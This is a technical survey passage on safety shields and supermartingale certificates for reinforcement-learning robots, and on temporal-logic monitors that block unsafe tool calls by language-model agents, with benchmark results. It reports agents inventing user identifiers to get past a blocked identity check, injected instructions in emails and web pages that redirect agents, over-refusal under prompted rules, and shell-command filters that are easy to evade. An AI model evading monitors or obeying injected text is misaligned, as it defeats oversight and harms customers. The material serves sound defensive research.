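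The shield needs a model that includes everything the environment can do, but it does not need transition probabilities. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The model gives only the possible flow rates, which are one to two litres per second in through an open valve and up to one litre per second out. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and the level must stay below 100.

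The guarantee no longer holds if the real tank ever behaves in a way the model rules out. The construction counts this as a win for the shield, which permits every action from then on. A designer should therefore treat any such observation as an alarm.

### When some risk is unavoidable

In this game, a one-in-a-million slip counts as much as a one-in-two slip. If the robot can never fully exclude the hazard, the safe set is empty and no such shield exists. RECREG, the recovery-based shield by Goodall and Belardinelli, instead allows a small total risk ε. It trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that only minimises the chance of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the chance of an eventual violation if the robot takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. The robot takes the action if this chance is below the allowance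 for that step, and otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

Each approved action adds less risk than its allowance, whatever the task policy proposes. The total risk is therefore at most the risk of following the backup policy from the start plus the sum of the allowances. The paper's theorem gives the bound as ε alone, which is right if the backup policy is free of risk from the start. If the backup's risk is 0.04 and the allowances add up to 0.05, the total can come close to 0.09, so the designer should subtract the backup's risk from the budget before setting the allowances.

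RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the shield knows:

- With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- With estimated probabilities, it holds with high confidence once the robot has tried every action in every state often enough. For 1,000 states, four actions and an allowance of 0.00005 per step, the bound is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ tries of each, up to a constant, even if excessive risks always show up within ten steps.
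- With no model, the shield learns the risks directly, much as Q-learning learns values, and the guarantee holds only in the limit.

The second and third modes assume that a known number of steps is enough to reveal any excessive risk. The table compares the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs the exact probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety probability | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
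|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four. Each method fell short of the required probability once, by no more than its reported margin of error.

### Why blocking actions does not secure liveness

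In the building where a loop connects the dock and an aisle, a robot in the aisle can drive on or wait. However long it has waited, it can still dock infinitely often from then on, so no single wait is an irreparable mistake. A shield that blocks only irreparable mistakes therefore permits every wait, and the robot can wait forever. Blocking all waits would solve the problem, but it would also forbid harmless pauses.

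A deadline turns the demand into a safety property. If the robot must dock at least once every 50 steps and needs 12 moves to get back, the shield lets it choose its own actions until 12 steps remain, then forces it to return. The automaton needs a counter to track the deadline. Goodall and Belardinelli tested a neural version of RECREG on the video game Seaquest with the rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes 31 automaton states. The neural version earned more reward than the baselines with a low rate of violations, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned model of the game. If slips can delay a robot without limit, no shield can guarantee that it meets a deadline in every run.

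*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) enforces liveness without a fixed deadline. It uses a map of the possible transitions, without their probabilities, to compute which actions the robot must never take, which it may take only finitely often, and which it must keep taking if it keeps returning to the same place. In the aisle, driving on belongs to the last group. Each time the robot waits instead, the shield makes driving on more likely at the next step.

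Suppose the trained policy drives on with probability 0.001. After n waits in a row, the shield adds 0.1n to the weight of driving on and rescales, which gives a probability of

$$\frac{0.001+0.1\,n}{1+0.1\,n}.$$

The robot now has a better than even chance of driving on within five steps, whereas the unshielded policy takes 1,000 steps on average. The shield also blocks any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot cannot wait more than 190 times in a row, so it keeps docking in every run.

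The designer can change the factor 0.1 while the robot is working, such as by raising it when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough factor keeps the expected reward as close as desired to that of the unshielded policy. But a smaller factor also allows longer waits.

### A quantity that must keep falling

A designer can also leave the policy alone and prove that it makes progress. For GF dock, the proof consists of a function V that gives every state a non-negative number, together with positive constants ε and M such that

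$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\le\begin{cases}V(s)-\varepsilon & \text{if } s \text{ is not at the dock}\\ V(s)+M & \text{if } s \text{ is at the dock}\end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state under the policy. Let τ be the number of steps until the robot docks. Each step away from the dock lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V cannot fall below 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\le\frac{V(s)}{\varepsilon}.$$

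A finite average means that the robot docks with probability 1. Its next step can raise the expected value of V by at most M, so that value stays finite and the robot docks again with probability 1. Repeating the argument shows that it docks infinitely often with probability 1.

For example, suppose a robot repeats a tour of 30 legs that starts and ends at the dock, and each attempt at a leg succeeds with probability 0.8. Let V be the number of legs left, or 0 at the dock. Away from the dock, V falls by 0.8 per step on average. At the dock, it rises by at most 29. With 29 legs left, the robot needs at most 29/0.8, or about 36, steps on average to return. The same V works if the true success probability is anywhere between 0.8 and 1. If the policy waits forever at a stop other than the dock, V stays constant and the condition fails.

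Each condition concerns a single step, but together they establish what happens over an infinite run. They also apply when there are infinitely many states. A random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale, so researchers call functions like V supermartingale certificates.

### Streett and parity conditions

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first such certificate for all omega-regular specifications. They use Streett conditions, which consist of pairs (A, B) and require that if A recurs forever, B does too. For each pair, the proof needs a non-negative function that

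- falls by at least ε on average in states that are in A but not in B,
- rises by at most M on average in states in B, and
- does not rise on average anywhere else.

For GF alarm → GF reset, V must fall at every alarm without a reset, and only a reset can raise it. If the resets stop, V can fall only finitely many more times, so the alarms must stop too. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) notes that a Büchi condition is the special case where A contains every state outside B. A parity condition needs one function for each odd number p, where A contains the states numbered p and B contains the states with larger even numbers.

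The function has to meet these conditions only on an invariant, a set of states that contains the start and that the robot never leaves. The invariant alone proves G ¬hazard, because it must exclude every state in which the robot has entered the hazard zone. A shield can supply the invariant, so V is needed only to prove liveness.

To find a certificate, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy assume that V is linear for each automaton state and use a solver to find the coefficients. In some problems the solver also finds the controller and the invariant. It solved each of the 11 test problems in under 30 seconds, but each specification concerns only a single number, such as a room's temperature. In one problem, a heating controller had to keep the room below 310 K and, if the room was cold infinitely often, also make it hot infinitely often. Giving the solver a shielded controller and its invariant cut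 the time from 28.6 to 4.6 seconds.

Some policies satisfy their specification but have no certificate of this kind. Suppose a robot in an endless corridor moves towards or away from the dock with equal probability at each step. It returns to the dock with probability 1, but its average return time is infinite, and a certificate would imply a finite average. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the first rules under which every system with countably many states that satisfies its specification with probability 1 has a certificate. The proof that a certificate exists does not provide a practical way to find it.

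Other certificates apply when the satisfaction probability is below 1, as in the slippery corridor that leads to the dock with probability 0.9. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) introduced such certificates for all omega-regular specifications and tested a prototype on random walks. Abate and Ichtchenko's rules can prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability.

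### Training a network to supply the proof

Linear functions are often too simple, so Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, use small neural networks to prove LTL specifications of computer chips. Chance plays no part in these proofs, which cover every possible input:

1. Translate the negated specification into a Büchi automaton and simulate random runs of the chip and the automaton together.
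2. Train a network whose output falls at every marked state and never rises elsewhere, until it makes no mistakes on the simulated steps.
3. Convert the network to integer arithmetic and have a solver search for any possible step, simulated or not, that breaks these conditions.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 2. If it establishes that there is none, the proof is complete.

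The network's output cannot fall forever, so the automaton can visit marked states only finitely often. It therefore accepts no run of the chip, which means no run violates the specification. A badly trained network can make the search for a proof fail but cannot produce a false proof, because the solver checks the final network.

In one example, a buffer repeatedly fills to seven packets and then empties, and the specification requires it to be both full and empty infinitely often. To find a violation, the automaton guesses that the buffer will never be full again. The network's output then decreases to 1 as the buffer fills. Once the buffer is full, the guess has failed, so the output doesn't have to decrease any further.

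With hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons, the method solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each. The leading commercial tool solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. Training usually took less than five minutes, and the solver's check took longer than training on 97% of tasks. Only four tasks needed retraining after a failed check. On one of the ten chip designs, training got stuck and the method solved no tasks.

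Trained policies in random environments are harder, because the check involves an expected value. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that reinforcement learning already estimates a suitable function. For GF dock, give a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and let U(s) be the policy's discounted reward from state s. If the policy always returns to the dock within a bounded average time, then

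$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-U(s)$$

is a certificate. As the robot approaches the dock, its next rewards come sooner, so U rises and W falls. This is the plain reward that can favour the wrong policy, but here it serves only to check a policy that someone has already chosen.

In the experiments, a robot moved on a slippery 20 × 20 grid with known probabilities. For each of eight specifications, the researchers tested one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The certificate passed the check for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, whose satisfaction probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

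The researchers computed these values exactly, whereas a neural network would only approximate them. If the average return time is at most 37 steps and γ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees that W falls by about 0.007 per step, although W can be as large as 100. An error of 0.004 in the network's estimates could make the check fail. In May 2026, the paper reported that no method yet existed for learning supermartingale certificates from data for omega-regular specifications in general, though methods did exist for narrower goals, including reaching a target while avoiding hazards.

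### What the proofs assume

A proof applies to a particular policy in a particular model, so it may no longer hold after further training or a change to the building. Errors in the model's probabilities may be harmless, as in the tour, where any success probability of at least 0.8 is enough. Missing transitions are more serious. For example, an engineer might leave out a one-in-a-million chance, on each circuit, that the robot slides from the dock loop into the dead end. The engineer could then validly prove that the modelled robot satisfies GF dock with probability 1, although the real robot satisfies it with probability 0.

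Shields and certificates also take the labels as given, so neither protects against a faulty sensor.

Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the robot works. A single observed transition that the model rules out shows that the model is wrong. Detecting a wrong probability requires statistics from many steps, and the data cannot reveal a possible transition that has not yet happened.

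## What happens when temporal specifications are applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent produces text, which affects the outside world only when it contains a tool call, such as an instruction to a shop's database to refund an order. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, accordingly define the agent's trace as a sequence of steps

$$(a_1,x_1,r_1),\ (a_2,x_2,r_2),\ \dots,\ (a_k,x_k,r_k),$$

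where aᵢ is a tool, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result. Suppose a customer called Ana asks a shop's support agent for her money back:

| Tool | Arguments | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find user | Ana's email address | Customer 17 | verified |
| Get order | Order 52 | Owner 17, $40, paid by card | none |
| Refund | Order 52, $40, card | Done | refund |

A fixed program computes the labels. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses some labels that record whether the agent has called a tool or whether an argument matches a pattern, and others that record how a number, such as the refund amount or the count of calls so far, compares with a limit. Labels that depend only on the call are available before the tool runs, so a monitor can block a refund that is too large. If a label depends on the tool's result, the monitor can't use it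 to block that call.

### Verify identity before a refund

A first attempt at this rule in LTL is ¬refund U verified. It is too strict, because U requires the verification to happen, so a session in which Ana only asks about opening hours violates it. Xiao and colleagues' formula for a similar rule allows for sessions without a refund:

$$(\neg\text{refund}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{verified})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{refund}$$

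The automaton for the rule "no refund before verification" starts in Unverified. Verification moves it to Verified, where it stays, and a refund in Unverified moves it to Broken. Before each call, the monitor works out the next state and blocks the call if that state is Broken. The rule is a safety property because every violation happens at a particular refund.

An agent that verifies Ana and then refunds an order belonging to another customer, Ben, still satisfies the formula. The label "verified" does not record who was verified, and a separate label for each customer would be impractical. The rule needs variables for calls and their data so that it can require every refund to have an earlier verification whose result is the order's owner. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes two existing monitoring tools, MonPoly and DejaVu, for rules of this form.

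Published rules differ in how much they check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent open an order only if an earlier lookup succeeded and returned the order's owner, whose identity the monitor confirms in the shop's database. A rule from He and colleagues lets the agent return an order if it has called one of two identity lookups, whatever the result. Another of their rules requires the order to appear in a customer profile that the agent has opened. Unless a tool's own conditions prevent it, an agent could look up Ana, open Ben's profile and return Ben's order without breaking either of these last two rules.

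### Three ways to enforce the rules

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, translates rules written in a small language, with constructs such as Before and After, into first-order logic. When the model proposes a tool call, a solver checks whether any finite continuation of the trace, with that call added, satisfies all the rules. If none does, the call would create a bad prefix, and Agent-C makes the model try again. It can discard just the faulty part of an open-weight model's text and continue from there, but it has to prompt a closed model again.

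ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, uses contracts written in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. After each action, ContrAgent rewrites each formula to keep only what remains to be satisfied. It blocks any call that would reduce a guarantee to "false", then sends the agent a message naming the contract the call would have broken and, where possible, the call to make first.

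The two checks can give different results. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation message after every refund and another forbids messages after a fraud alert. If the agent proposes a refund after an alert, Agent-C rejects it because no continuation satisfies both rules. ContrAgent checks each rule separately and allows the refund because each can still be met. Its advance search for conflicting rules does not catch this conflict, because a session without refunds satisfies both.

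Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, verifies a plan before the agent acts. The model writes the plan as a small program whose branches depend on tool results, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels an airline booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The model has eight attempts to repair a faulty plan. The agent may depart from the plan during execution, but a monitor checks each call, and if it blocks one, the agent can use the plan to decide what to do next.

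### What the experiments found

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. A study by He and colleagues used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and terminals. The table gives the share of tasks without a violation, then the share completed without a violation.

| System | Tasks | Model | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
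|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Retail | Qwen3-32B | 38%, 26% | 100%, 53% |
| Agent-C | Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93%, 77% | 100%, 80% |
| Agent-C | Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70%, 42% | 100%, 44% |
| Soteria | Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82%, 52% | 100%, 88% |
| Soteria | Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88%, 47% | 100%, 90% |
| Soteria | Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56%, 12% | 100%, 19% |

Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that the experimenters use for scoring, so its 100% score shows that the monitor works, not that the rules are right. He et al. corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. With verified plans but no monitor, 20% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash still contained a violation.

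The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but they vary. On Toolathlon, Opus finished 30% of tasks without enforcement, counting those with violations, and 19% with Soteria. In five runs on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at each plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks and the rule-based monitor AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

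Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, where company procedures permit some customer requests and forbid others. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting made the agent refuse too often, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

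In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for blocking. In one τ-bench study with two open-weight models, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the verifier tax. They attribute Agent-C's better results to its generating a permitted alternative to the blocked call. They rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" for the verifier tax and for six of the field's other eight main claims, mostly because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

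### Do any of the rules demand liveness?

All three systems evaluate finite traces, and none uses a Büchi or parity condition. Most of their rules concern the current call or what must have happened before it. He et al. list 98 rules, and only two require a later action, which is that the agent read a file back after writing or editing it.

He and colleagues call these two rules liveness obligations. They would be liveness obligations over an infinite run, but over a finite trace they require only that no file is left unread at the last step. Soteria also forbids loops in plans, so the length of the plan sets a deadline for the reading.

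The other systems can express similar requirements. Agent-C's After can require the agent to close every file it opens, and Xiao and colleagues discuss G(refund → F confirmation). ContrAgent keeps this requirement pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the confirmation never comes. Agent-C marks a session that ends with unmet obligations as an error, and its guarantee covers only sessions that end normally. A monitor can block a wrong call but cannot make a model that has stopped working send the confirmation.

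The rules also don't require an agent to finish the customer's task, so it can avoid most violations by doing very little. The benchmarks score task completion separately. In retail tasks that called for a change to an order, Opus 4.6 without enforcement attempted the expected change only 57% of the time. In 23 tasks, it transferred the customer to a human.

### Agents without a set end

Finite traces suit these agents because their sessions end. A conversation ends when the customer leaves, and He et al. stop any task after 100 steps. Dantas et al. likewise define a plan as a finite sequence and evaluate its safety with LTLf.

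Suppose instead that an agent looks after a company's inbox indefinitely. The final check never takes place, so "every request is eventually answered" stays pending even if the agent ignores half the requests. The owner can replace "eventually" with a deadline, which ContrAgent can express because its labels include the time since an event. The owner can also treat each request as a separate finite trace, but then something other than the agent must decide when an unanswered request has failed.

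Safety rules need changes too, because the end of a session silently resets them. In an endless run, the automaton for the refund rule would stay in Verified after a single verification in January and allow refunds in December. The rule has to state when a verification expires, for instance at each logout:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{logout}\rightarrow((\neg\text{refund}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{verified})\lor\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{refund})\big)$$

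The specification includes both this formula and the original one, which still covers the time before the first logout. Similarly, "at most two transfers" becomes a lifetime limit unless the counter resets. A monitor that records which customers the agent has verified needs more and more memory if verifications never expire.

Owners of such agents may also care about rates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which labels the messages in a conversation and checks rules about the conversation's past. According to the survey, TemporalGuard's logic cannot express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window, because such a limit requires a language with arithmetic.

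### From policy documents to formulas

Someone has to turn a written policy into formulas, and a well-formed formula can have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, so a syntax check would have missed most of the errors. The best fine-tuned model was correct 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the task was not temporal logic, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate policies.

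Mistakes can survive expert review. Xiao and colleagues print this formula for the policy that sending a message requires a new confirmation after the agent reads untrusted content:

$$(\neg\text{send}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{confirm})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{send}$$

The formula doesn't mention reading, so it gets two cases wrong. An agent satisfies it by getting a confirmation, then reading a malicious web page and sending a message, which the policy forbids. The policy allows an agent that has read nothing to send a message without confirmation, but this violates the formula. Replacing the ellipsis in "G(read → …)" with the formula corrects both errors.

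Rules can also be missing. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe traces from SOPBench, their contracts caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the most influential label by hand raised this only to 75.4%, and they attribute the remaining misses to cases that no contract covered.

All three groups use language models to translate English into formal specifications, and they check the results in different ways. Xiao et al. translate each formula back into English for a person to review, and leave fully automatic translation to future work. He et al. compare the formulas with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each benchmark. Kamath et al. had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules and got the same scores as with handwritten ones, 100% conformance and 42.11% of tasks completed. That test covered one policy and one agent model, and the generated rules contained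 some unnecessary checks.

### Labels that depend on meaning

It is easy to check whether an agent called the refund tool, but harder to check whether it deleted important data, especially when it works through a general command line. *Tether* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must not upload a file copied from a server on a given list unless it has rewritten the file since. The rule can be stated directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but with a shell tool each event is a string of text, and the rule can only approximate the intention.

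Two of He and colleagues' Toolathlon rules show how such approximations fail. One blocks any command that contains "rm -rf" or one of three similar strings. It misses "rm -r -f data", which also deletes a whole folder. The other protects data files by blocking commands that contain both "rm" and an extension such as ".csv". It would block "python transform.py sales.csv", because "transform" contains "rm".

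Attackers can exploit what labels leave out. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent by replaying recorded attacks on 22 models, using text hidden in an email or web page to try to redirect the agent. ContrAgent's contracts block consequential tool calls if the target comes from such text and the task doesn't legitimately need it. They reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the harm was in the agent's written reply. The rest used tool calls with arguments that were legitimate in themselves. Xiao and colleagues say that ContrAgent enforces only what tool calls reveal and that harmful content needs a separate check. They also acknowledge that ContrAgent loses track of information once the model has rewritten it.

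### No model of what happens next

Planners and shields rely on a model of what can happen next. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, similarly uses a Büchi automaton to describe all the infinite traces a system can produce. No one has such a description for a language model together with its customers and the websites it reads.

Without a model of the environment, a monitor can check only whether some continuation of the agent's run would satisfy the rules, not whether the agent can produce it. Suppose the agent must refund every order it cancels to the original card. It cancels an order, but the card account has closed and the refund tool rejects every attempt. The monitor does not flag the cancellation, because a later successful refund would satisfy the rule, even though the agent cannot make one.

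Soteria supplies part of the missing model by giving each tool a contract that states when the agent may call it and what results it can return. The plan verifier considers every result the contracts allow. If the refund tool's contract includes rejection, the verifier can refuse a plan that cancels first and has no way to recover. He and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on accurate contracts. Soteria stops if a result contradicts a contract, but by then the tool has already acted.

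Another approach is to learn a model from an agent's past behaviour. ProbGuard, by Dantas and colleagues, fits a Markov chain (a model with transition probabilities but no choice of actions) to recorded traces and estimates the risk of a future violation. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. It needs earlier runs from the same domain, and a chain fitted to one language model may not fit the model that replaces it.
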